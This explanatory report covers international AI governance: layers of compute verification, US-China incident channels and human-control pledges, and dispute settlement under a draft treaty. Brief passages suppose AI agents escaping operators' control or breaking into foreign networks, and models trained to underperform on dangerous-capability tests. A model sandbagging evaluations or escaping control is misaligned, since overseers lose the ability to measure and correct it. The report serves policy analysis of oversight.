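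Sampling is therefore powerful, but it requires re-runs that work and a place to do them. A government won't run its code on a rival's computers, so the re-runs need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) looks for ways to check compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work is what the operator says it is, that the models pass any required tests, and that no undeclared work is taking place at known or hidden data centres. Drawing on 18 interviews with experts, the paper describes six layers of verification. Each layer, if fully built, could be sufficient on its own, so the others would still work if one failed.

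The first layer is security built into the chips. Some chips can already block unapproved software from starting, or run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't read. Future chips might also log traces of their work for confidential analysis. This layer could show more than any other about how people use the chips, but each government would have to trust the company that made them, which may be in a rival country.

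The second layer is a network tap, a device that copies the data passing between chips. Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, and inspectors could compare this traffic with the declared job. Both governments would examine the device beforehand.

The third layer is sensors that measure quantities such as electric power. A power meter shows roughly how much a chip is calculating, but not what. For example, 20,000 chips and their cooling might draw 28 megawatts at full load. If the meter reads 28 megawatts while the register lists half the chips as idle, the register is wrong. Inspectors would combine the readings with re-runs of declared jobs on physically secured chips.

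The other three layers rely on people. Governments could protect and reward employees who report violations. They could also interview staff and compare their answers, and use their own spies.

| Layer | What it could prove | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security | Which programs and models ran | Almost anything on the chip, if the security fails | Basic versions are common, but none is proven against a determined state |
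| Network taps | That a cluster ran only the declared job | Models, data and code, if the device leaks | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors and re-runs | That declared jobs account for the computing done | Little from power readings, much more from re-runs | Needs sensors, trusted data centres and better tests |
| Whistleblowers | That a violation took place | Whatever staff know, unless the rules limit what they may report | Could start soon |
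| Interviews | That staff accounts conflict | The same | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | That a hidden site or project exists | Whatever the spies find | Already in use, but outsiders can't easily check the findings |

The protection from six layers of verification depends on how independently they fail. If each layer had a 50% chance of missing a violation, independently of the others, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. If they amounted to only two independent layers, they would all miss it 25% of the time. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but the network taps and the sensors both depend on trusted data centres to analyse the results, and a small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. The true figure is probably in between.

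Researchers also disagree about whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective, while Baker and colleagues say this is unclear because it depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are. If a secret project needs 200 people and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that someone does. With 20 people, the chance is 18%. Whistleblowers will therefore become less useful as AI does more of the work in AI research, which is another reason to track its share of that work.

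Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets, slow innovation or concentrate power. They would exempt small-scale computing and require several parties to approve any use of verification devices that can also shut chips down. They also point out that proving a developer obeyed a technical rule doesn't show that the rule makes anyone safer.

### Sending inspectors instead

Most of the devices in the first three layers don't exist in a form that rival governments could rely on. In a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace them. For example, inspectors could start locating chips immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips there and installing cameras to make sure no one removes any.

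The high-tech alternative is a chip that proves its location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 km from the server. Delaying the reply could make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. This method would reveal only a rough location and wouldn't require a visit. But each chip signs its replies with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

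Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres, which can be hard to find, because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips.

Another proposal is to physically limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space. Producing 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, requires sending only 0.4 megabytes a second. But groups that train a model together have to share updates to it. For a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, one full update is two million megabytes, which would take 23 days to send at one megabyte a second. Training normally takes many thousands of updates.

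This idea suits rivals well because inspectors would look at cables without seeing any code. Re-running jobs is much more intrusive. Relying on inspectors' access instead of technology also brings back the trade-off between transparency and security that made Iraq resist inspections in the 1990s. A rival can learn which buildings to sabotage even from a simple count of chips. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will from the start. With enough of it, inspectors could do a great deal soon, but a government with little trust in its rival might prefer to wait for devices that reveal less.

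### A draft agreement on superintelligence

In November 2025 the same institute published a draft treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before it is safe to do so. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce much lower limits than those in the examples above:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, or use more than 10²³ to train an existing model further.
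- Developers would have to declare training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations and accept monitoring.
- Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into a declared facility, where inspectors could check its use.
- Governments would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and parties could ask for inspections of suspected sites. Verifying the ban on research would rely more on interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

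By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which is 20 times the draft's limit. Under the draft, people could keep using existing models, but no company could train a new one at today's scale.

Such a low limit makes compute accounting very demanding. The data centre with 20,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ calculations in 35 hours, so inspectors would have to confirm 99.6% of its chip-hours over a year to rule out such a run. Random re-runs would not be enough, and inspectors would need constant monitoring or physical limits such as slow connections. The threshold for small clusters is easier to defend. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would need about five years to reach 10²⁴, though a hundred such clusters would need only 18 days if they could work together.

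### What could slip through

Hidden chips are a concern for any treaty between large countries. If a country has two million chips and inspectors miss 1% of them, the missing 20,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations in 145 days. Tracking chips from the factory would prevent this for new chips, but the parties would have to rely on sales records, spies and whistleblowers to find those already sold. A secret project would also need power, cooling and skilled staff, any of which might help intelligence agencies detect it.

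Distributed training lets separate sites work on one model, so verification has to cover small sites too. Scher and Thiergart mention groups of about 5,000 chips that could together carry out a large training run. As distributed training improves, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller sites, which would cost more and bring inspections to more businesses that have nothing to do with the treaty.

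More efficient algorithms weaken any fixed limit on compute. Governments can respond by lowering the limit or restricting research on algorithms, but both are difficult. A lower limit requires inspectors to account for more computing, and the research may take only a few people and a modest number of chips. Larsen and colleagues still want limits on algorithmic progress, because otherwise the backlog of unused methods keeps growing.

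Work done after pretraining may be the hardest to control. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time producing attempts at problems, which can look from outside like ordinary use. Slow connections between groups of chips would hamper updates to the model but not the attempts. Scher and Thiergart focus on pretraining and accept that a future agreement may have to cover later training and everyday use. The institute's draft sets a separate limit for later training, but that limit is a tenth of the main one, so a violation would be even easier to hide among ordinary jobs.

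Supporters of verification can argue that arms treaties have never needed perfect detection. Paul Nitze's standard requires only that inspectors find a significant violation in time to respond, and in the arming game even a moderate chance of discovery deterred a fairly patient government. This argument works for a training run that lasts months, as long as inspectors check during the run. It is less convincing for a new algorithm or a copied model, because a cheater can keep either one even after being caught.

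### How long it would take to build

Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could be verified even if governments need verification very soon, though most of the methods they describe require years of research first. Inspectors could begin counting chips immediately. They estimate that one version of a secure processor could be designed and tested in under two years, then added to existing chips. The processor would sit beside an AI chip, check its work and disable it in case of tampering. Work on trusted data centres and a complete register of chips would also need to start early.

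Baker and colleagues similarly expect whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence to provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect the devices to remain open to evasion until engineers solve a long list of problems, and they recommend public funding, trials with willing companies, and teams paid to try to defeat each device. A government could therefore start with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence and add devices later, but until then it would have to accept more intrusive visits and weaker evidence.

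Developing the secure processor would be quick by the standards of arms control, where scientists spent two decades working out how to monitor nuclear tests. But OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 in about a year, and thezvi calls GPT-6.2 a "huge leap" in pretraining.

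## What confidence-building measures for AI exist or have been proposed?

Most of the devices for verifying limits on AI are years away, but governments can warn each other about accidents without them. Since 2024 the United States and China have reached three short understandings on human control of AI and on reporting incidents. Researchers have proposed more detailed measures, and other governments have drawn up their own declarations.

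### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither government was known to be planning to hand that decision to software, so they gave up little by agreeing. The agreement also didn't cover AI systems that advise leaders. If such a system mistook a research rocket for a missile, as Russian radar crews did in 1995, and a president ordered a strike because of it, the strike would still be consistent with the agreement because a human made the decision.

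American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. Three weeks later, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) called for a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI accidents. But the two governments held no further official dialogue on AI for more than two years, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing.

The talks resumed in September 2026, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the AI talks took place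 alongside trade negotiations.

By the end of the visit, China and the US had agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next session in November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

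The U.S. and Chinese governments used different names for the technology in their statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote "AI" in both places. Donald Trump had introduced the new term because he dislikes the word AI. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, but the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use its term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The difference in meaning could matter if anyone tried to apply the text strictly. An SI incident in the administration's sense could involve almost any chatbot or drone, whereas in the researchers' sense it could involve only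 a kind of system that most of them think nobody has built yet.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The broader version would require a person to take part each time a drone chose a target, while under the narrower one a general could approve an offensive and leave every later decision to software.

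China has not published a matching account. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, but the report doesn't mention an understanding about military decisions. The declaration that Trump and Xi issued with Vladimir Putin the same day, which Xinhua published in full, doesn't mention AI. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

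Even the broad version would allow very different amounts of human review. Suppose five officers, each working an eight-hour shift, review the targets that an AI system proposes. If it proposes 600 a day, they have four minutes for each one. If it proposes 6,000, they have 24 seconds and will probably approve nearly everything. Humans take part in every decision in both cases, and a rival watching by satellite couldn't tell the two apart.

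Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said the same week that he opposed strong regulation.

### What would set off an alert?

Public reports do not make clear whether the dialogue due in November took place. Bessent had said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" it. He expected the two sides to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 24 November, a caption to Gilad Abiri's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the session as set for November.

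The two governments also did not name the offices that would staff the incident channel when they announced it. The choice matters because a finance ministry, a cyber agency and a military command would hear about different incidents and have different powers to act on them. Bessent and He, who led the preparatory talks, are mainly economic officials.

Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 (Sing Tao), in *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), linked the channel to AI agents that escape their operators' control. A Chinese source close to the talks told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, that the negotiators had run short of time in September and had left the specifics for November. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's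 state broadcaster, listed what they still had to settle:

- what counts as a major risk, and what model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control;
- which incidents a government must report, and how quickly;
- what information it must share;
- what happens if it fails to report.

A government may also be unable to report an incident because it doesn't know one has happened. During the Cold War, armed forces knew about their own missile tests and exercises. A private company will usually be the first to know that one of its AI agents has broken into a foreign computer network, and it may prefer not to disclose it.

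Suppose agents based in country A cause 100 serious cyber incidents in country B, 70 by accident and 30 on the orders of A's government. The government reports every accident it hears about in time, and also passes off six of the deliberate attacks as accidents. The table shows how likely B should think it is that an incident was an accident.

| | After an alert from A | With no alert from A |
|---|---|---|
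| A's companies report 60 of the 70 accidents in time | 91% | 29% |
| A's companies report 20 of the 70 accidents in time | 77% | 68% |

Without a channel, B would put the chance at 70%. If A's companies report promptly, B learns a lot from an alert and even more from silence. Otherwise, the channel barely changes B's estimate. So the channel between governments needs good reporting rules within each country. A California law passed in 2025 gives large AI developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fifteen days may be enough for studying accident trends, but it is far too long for a government deciding whether it is under attack.

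Yuyuan Tantian saw California as a possible place to start for another reason. State senator Jerry McNerney told it that cooperation might move slowly at the federal level, and that California could test arrangements that others might then copy. A state can regulate companies within its borders, but it cannot decide what the Pentagon or the Chinese army reports.

### Why these steps are not arms control

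In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues that the September agreement is a confidence-building measure. The dialogue and the channel are voluntary, have no verification or enforcement, and would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power between them.

Lonergan also explains why both governments might want such steps while they race each other. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan gives AI a central place. But both countries have nuclear weapons, and both are adding AI to their armed forces and military decision-making. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. A warning channel addresses that danger without asking either side to slow down. However, Lonergan notes that China's leaders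 also worry that AI could threaten the regime and the party, so they may want to discuss incidents that Washington would regard as free speech.

Lonergan was writing two weeks before the Shenzhen summit, and the understanding Bessent described there fits the label less well. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions restricts how armed forces may use a technology, so it is more like the Geneva Protocol's ban on using chemical weapons than like a hotline. But, as with autonomous weapons, the victims of an attack couldn't tell whether the other side had kept its promise. For now the understanding is best seen as a statement of intent. It may still help inside each government, because an officer who objects to removing people from a decision can now point to what their president said.

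### Measures that researchers have proposed

Much of the current thinking goes back to a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, at the University of California, held in 2023. The participants applied the cold-war idea of confidence-building to large general-purpose models. They suggested setting up crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents, publishing documents that describe each model, labelling AI-generated content so that people can trace it, holding joint exercises, and sharing data and tests. They recognised that private companies build most of these models, so governments can't carry out many of the measures alone.

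The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) sorted the risks of AI before choosing measures. It separated risks that arise from the technology, such as unreliable systems, hacking and operators who trust a machine too much, from the risks these create between states, such as miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons. This order is sensible because a measure that reduces one risk may do nothing about another. For example, a hotline can help after a drone malfunctions, but it won't stop an operator from trusting a machine's bad advice.

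The main proposals would each ask something different of governments.

| Measure | What it would require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | Agreed definitions, deadlines and an office with staff at all hours | Companies often know before governments do |
| Notice of tests | Advance word of large military AI trials, with their place and purpose | Software tests can take place where nobody sees them |
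| Shared evaluation methods | Common tasks, scoring rules and testing conditions | Tests for dangerous abilities can themselves be dangerous to share |
| Model documentation | A description of what a model can do, where it fails and how its developer tested it | Armed forces keep their best systems secret |
| Joint exercises | Officials from both countries rehearse an AI incident together | Each side learns how the other makes decisions in a crisis |
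| Rules for autonomous systems that meet | Agreed signals, distances and responses for drones and uncrewed ships | Neither side can easily check the other's software |

Giving advance notice of AI tests would copy a measure that worked reasonably well for missiles and army manoeuvres. Notice is most useful when others can see the test and might mistake it for an attack, such as when hundreds of drones take off near a border. A software test in a laboratory alarms nobody, so there is less reason to announce it, and doing so would mostly help a rival's spies.

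Shared evaluation methods matter because two careful testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous cyberattack each time it tries. A government that tests it once will probably conclude that the model can't do it, while a government that allows 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of seeing it succeed. Agreeing on the number of attempts would make their results easier to compare, and each government could run the agreed test itself without showing the other its models. Tests for the most dangerous capabilities are harder to share. A list of questions about making a virus more contagious would be useful to someone who wanted to make one, and a developer that knew the questions in advance could train a model to do badly on them.

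Developers of commercial models already publish documentation, often called a model card or system card. A rival's armed forces can use it to learn how a model tends to fail. This might reassure them if they know the other country's command centres use the model, though it might also show them how to trick it. Few governments would publish the same information about a targeting system. They could more easily describe their procedures, such as how they test a system before using it and who has the authority to switch it off.

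In a joint exercise, officials might work out whom to call and what to ask if an AI agent of unknown origin shut down a port. It costs little and quickly exposes practical problems, such as two governments using the same word for different things. But officials might not behave as they would in a real crisis if they suspected the other side of trying to learn their plans.

In 2021, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the defence analyst Paul Scharre proposed rules for encounters between autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Captains in 1972 could judge each other's intentions and hold back, but two programs may react to each other in ways that neither side's engineers expected. If two autonomous patrol vessels each respond to any move by going one step further, and each response takes two seconds, they will go through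 ten steps in 20 seconds, before an officer on either side has had time to intervene. A rule that every autonomous vessel must back away or wait for a human after the second step would interrupt the sequence. Each navy could test its own vessels against the rule. It couldn't check the other navy's software, but it could watch how the other's vessels behaved at sea, which is how the US and Soviet navies judged compliance in the cold war.

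Some of these measures need a permanent body to run them. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose one that would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for the two countries to notify each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, cyber specialists and company representatives. The two countries would adapt existing defence channels, such as the telephone link between their defence ministries, to handle military AI incidents.

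Godek and Elmgren's main model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude from such precedents that the two countries can keep a dialogue going if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. But China called off meetings under the agreement in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. An AI dialogue that grew out of trade talks could be just as easy to suspend in the next quarrel over tariffs or chips. Routine exchanges between technical staff might attract less attention and last longer, as they did at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

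### Declarations beyond the two great powers

In February 2026, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on responsible military use of AI. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 endorsed 20 principles that are not legally binding. These countries affirmed that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons, and supported clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing, and training for the people who use the systems. They also agreed to share information about how they oversee military AI where national security allows.

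Neither the United States nor China endorsed them. Both had endorsed a vaguer call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, along with about 60 other countries. The United States also endorsed the second summit's document, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Support fell as the texts became more specific. The remaining countries can still build confidence among themselves, but few of them are rivals that might go to war with each other.

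The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, issued on 9 November 2026, is unusual because companies signed it alongside governments. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, were the first to join. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits to risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

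Companies are the first to learn of an incident, so having them on board helps with the problem in the example of countries A and B. But the signatories can decide when testing is appropriate and which incidents are serious. Suppose there are 20 leading developers, each equally likely to have the next serious incident, and ten have promised to share alerts. If those ten keep their promise 80% of the time, the others will hear about 40% of serious incidents. Persuading more developers to sign would help more than getting the existing signatories to keep their promise every time, which would raise the figure only to 50%.

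On 30 November, Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain wants to start with a larger group, and will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposed compact does not yet bind anyone.

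The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, which gives the British proposal an advantage over A Coruña and Paris. But the G20 works by consensus, so any of the three can weaken the text, as Russia did in the talks on autonomous weapons. Xi and Trump have both spoken in favour of human control, so they might accept that part, but independent checks will be harder to agree on. At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI worldwide, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

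### Do these steps replace limits or prepare for them?

People who want binding limits on AI have reason to be suspicious of confidence-building measures. Leaders can announce a hotline, take credit for acting on AI safety and continue the AI race. Bessent counted the understanding on military AI among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. The US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the summit. Each new dialogue also takes up the time of the few officials who understand the subject.

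R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, raises the opposite worry in *AI Dialogue with China*. It supports talks on shared concerns, crisis channels and military AI, because none of these would constrain American developers. But it warns that the talks could drift towards enforceable limits, which other countries would use to catch up. It gives the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention as examples of agreements that started with talk. The naval treaty is a poor example of drift, because the United States called the 1921 conference to limit armaments and proposed scrapping battleships on the opening day.

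Others hope for the outcome that R Street fears. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argued that the two governments should use them to discuss pacing the development of the most advanced AI. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends starting with easy exchanges of information on technical threats where the two countries' interests mostly align, before moving to deeper cooperation. Abiri would have the dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. Each country would still regulate its own companies, but the dialogue would cover obligations as well as warnings.

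Confidence-building measures have sometimes been followed by binding arms limits, but not always. European states agreed to optional observers in 1975, compulsory inspections in 1986, and limits on tanks and aircraft in 1990. But Mikhail Gorbachev's change of policy explains much of the later progress, and the early measures might not have led to limits without it. The five main nuclear powers have discussed reducing nuclear risks for well over a decade without agreeing on any limits.

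A more basic weakness in the claim that these steps replace real limits on AI is that neither government has offered the other any such limits. Trump rejected global regulation at the same summit. Without the incident channel, there would most likely have been no agreement. Substitution would be a greater danger if negotiators came close to a binding deal and a government offered another dialogue instead, much as the parties to the autonomous weapons talks settled for two more years of expert work.

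Only some of these measures would prepare for limits on AI. A statement that humans should stay in control would not help inspectors. Shared tests and definitions would be more useful, because a limit on what models can do needs an agreed way of measuring it, and a government that has spent years comparing test results with a rival will have a better idea of which results to believe. Incident reports could also change what governments want, by showing them how often their own systems fail. This process took 15 years in Europe, and it would have to be faster for AI to affect the models that companies are building now.

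## Who would settle disputes and respond to violations under an AI agreement?

A government that suspects a rival of breaking an AI agreement needs somewhere to take its complaint. The main parties could discuss it in a private commission, as Washington and Moscow did over missiles. They could set up an international agency with its own inspectors, like the IAEA. Or they could ask an independent technical panel to establish the facts and leave governments to judge them, much as five countries' admirals did after the Dogger Bank shooting.

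| | Private commission | International agency | Technical panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can start a case** | Either main party | The agency's inspectors, or any member | A party or an agency |
| **How fast it could act** | Within hours, if both sides want to | Days where inspectors already have access, months if a board must vote | Days, if the parties have approved the experts in advance |
| **Who sees secret material** | The parties' own officials | The agency's staff | A few vetted experts, who pass on only their conclusions |
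| **Who decides** | Both parties, by agreement | A board of member states | Nobody, so governments act on the facts as they see fit |

How fast any of them must act depends on where the limit is set. The data centre with 20,000 chips described earlier would need months to exceed 10²⁶ calculations, which leaves time for letters and visits. It would pass 10²⁴ in a day and a half, so inspectors would already have to be in the building.

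### A council of two

The most detailed procedure is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). An Executive Council would be in charge, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body under it would run the monitoring.

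Any party could raise a concern. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation didn't satisfy the accuser, the Council could call a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Both the host and the accuser would have to approve the inspectors. If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

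But the Council could act only by consensus. If the United States accused China, China could block both the inspection and the finding. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless the convention's council votes to stop it. The draft does let a single party use force on "credible evidence", with the Council reviewing the action afterwards. Either country would therefore need the other's consent for an inspection but not for an air strike. It would be safer to let either of them order an inspection alone, within the draft's limit of 20 a year for each country.

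The veto would matter less at declared sites, where American and Chinese inspectors would already be present. Inspectors from either country could stop a training run above 10²² calculations from starting, though a careful cheater would use an undeclared site instead.

The draft would also require a developer to submit all its training code and data before such a run, although inspectors couldn't take copies away. The technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments. A French or Indian company would therefore have to reveal its work to two foreign governments, and that might keep third countries from joining.

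### An atomic energy agency for AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an International AI Agency with the same three jobs as the IAEA: setting safety standards, monitoring and inspecting, and spreading the benefits of the technology. It would grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes. At first it would check whether companies had published what they promised, then try remote monitoring, and later audit data centres. Under a companion agreement, countries could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their AI regulation.

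An agency can open a case without anyone making an accusation. In one scheme Belfield describes, a national auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. An international agency could routinely ask about late answers.

Critics doubt that the nuclear model fits AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that inspectors cannot count AI capabilities as they can centrifuges. Belfield replies that they can monitor the training run instead. Both points seem right, since an agency could settle a dispute about how many chips a site holds but would struggle with one about whether a model is dangerous. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) confirms that remote monitoring is also some way off.

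Withholding chips would work best against countries that import them. The United States designs most of the leading chips and China is building its own industry, so the threat would be weakest against these two countries, whose race matters most.

China would also want to know who runs the agency. In July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating AI. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), they agreed on independent testing and a body led by the United States. China is unlikely to let an American-led body judge whether it has broken the agreement.

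An AI agreement could have several institutions handle disputes and violations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that several scholars would combine functions from different organisations instead of copying the IAEA. Inspectors could collect evidence, a panel could report what the evidence shows, and a private commission could negotiate the remedy.

### What the UN's bodies can do

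The UN already has something like the technical panel. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and its 40 members presented their first report in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. A fact-finding body in a dispute would need the same restraint. But the UN panel assesses the state of the science, has no inspectors, and has a three-year remit.

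The Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance at the same time. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as a "non-negotiating format" in which governments, companies and scientists exchange views for two days a year. It doesn't draft binding treaties, and it can't hear complaints or order remedies. The UN gave it no new money from the regular budget. It first met in Geneva in July, and its present mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

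On 23 November 2026, in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to go further and develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states should use the panel and the Dialogue to build cooperation, including common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A secretary-general can't impose such a framework, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so the deadline will fall during his successor's term.

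In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure", ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported. China is setting up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them. For now, the UN might help most in a dispute by providing a list of experts whom both sides accept.

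### Neutral staff at data centres

Another option, modelled on peacekeeping, is to station neutral personnel at large data centres with the host's consent. They could watch the power meters, log chip deliveries and answer small questions before they led to accusations. A government that accepted them would give its rival some evidence that it meant to comply.

If a government expelled them and started a forbidden run, they could make sure everyone knew but could not stop it. Under a limit as low as 10²⁴, that warning might come only a day or so before the violation, so the chips would need physical restrictions as well.

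Expulsion can also help to start a war, as it did when Egypt expelled UN peacekeepers from Sinai in 1967. An AI agreement could make expulsion less alarming by requiring two weeks' notice and keeping the chips switched off until the staff had left and the two governments had met.

Like peacekeepers, staff who needed the host's permission to stay would have a reason to overlook problems. This would be harder if their meter readings went automatically to both governments. The sites that hosted them would also tend to be those with the least to hide, so a year without reported problems there would show little about the rest of the country.

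### Who would pay for the inspectors?

Under the draft treaty, only members of the Executive Council fund the inspectorate, initially the United States and China. If they split the cost evenly, either could halve the inspectorate's budget by withholding its share. The United States has withheld contributions to UN peacekeeping in the past. The two countries could reduce this risk by paying a year's budget into a reserve before the agreement takes effect.

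An inspectorate would cost little by the industry's standards. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips for a data centre with 20,000 of them would cost about $625 million. An inspectorate the size of the whole IAEA, which has a budget of a little over €400 million, would cost less each year than those chips. Governments could also charge the industry a 0.5% fee on chip sales, which would raise $500 million for every $100 billion sold, though a government that collected the fee could still refuse to hand it over.

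### A dispute from start to finish

Suppose countries A and B have agreed to limit training runs to 10²⁶ calculations and to declare every large cluster. They have a private commission, a pool of inspectors from countries both accept, and a technical panel. B has declared a data centre with 20,000 chips, which draws 28 megawatts at full load. A's infrared satellite images show the centre's cooling plant giving off about 42 megawatts of heat, and the increase began when a new hall opened. The extra power could run another 10,000 chips. If all 30,000 were used to train one model, the run would exceed the limit 96 days after the hall opened.

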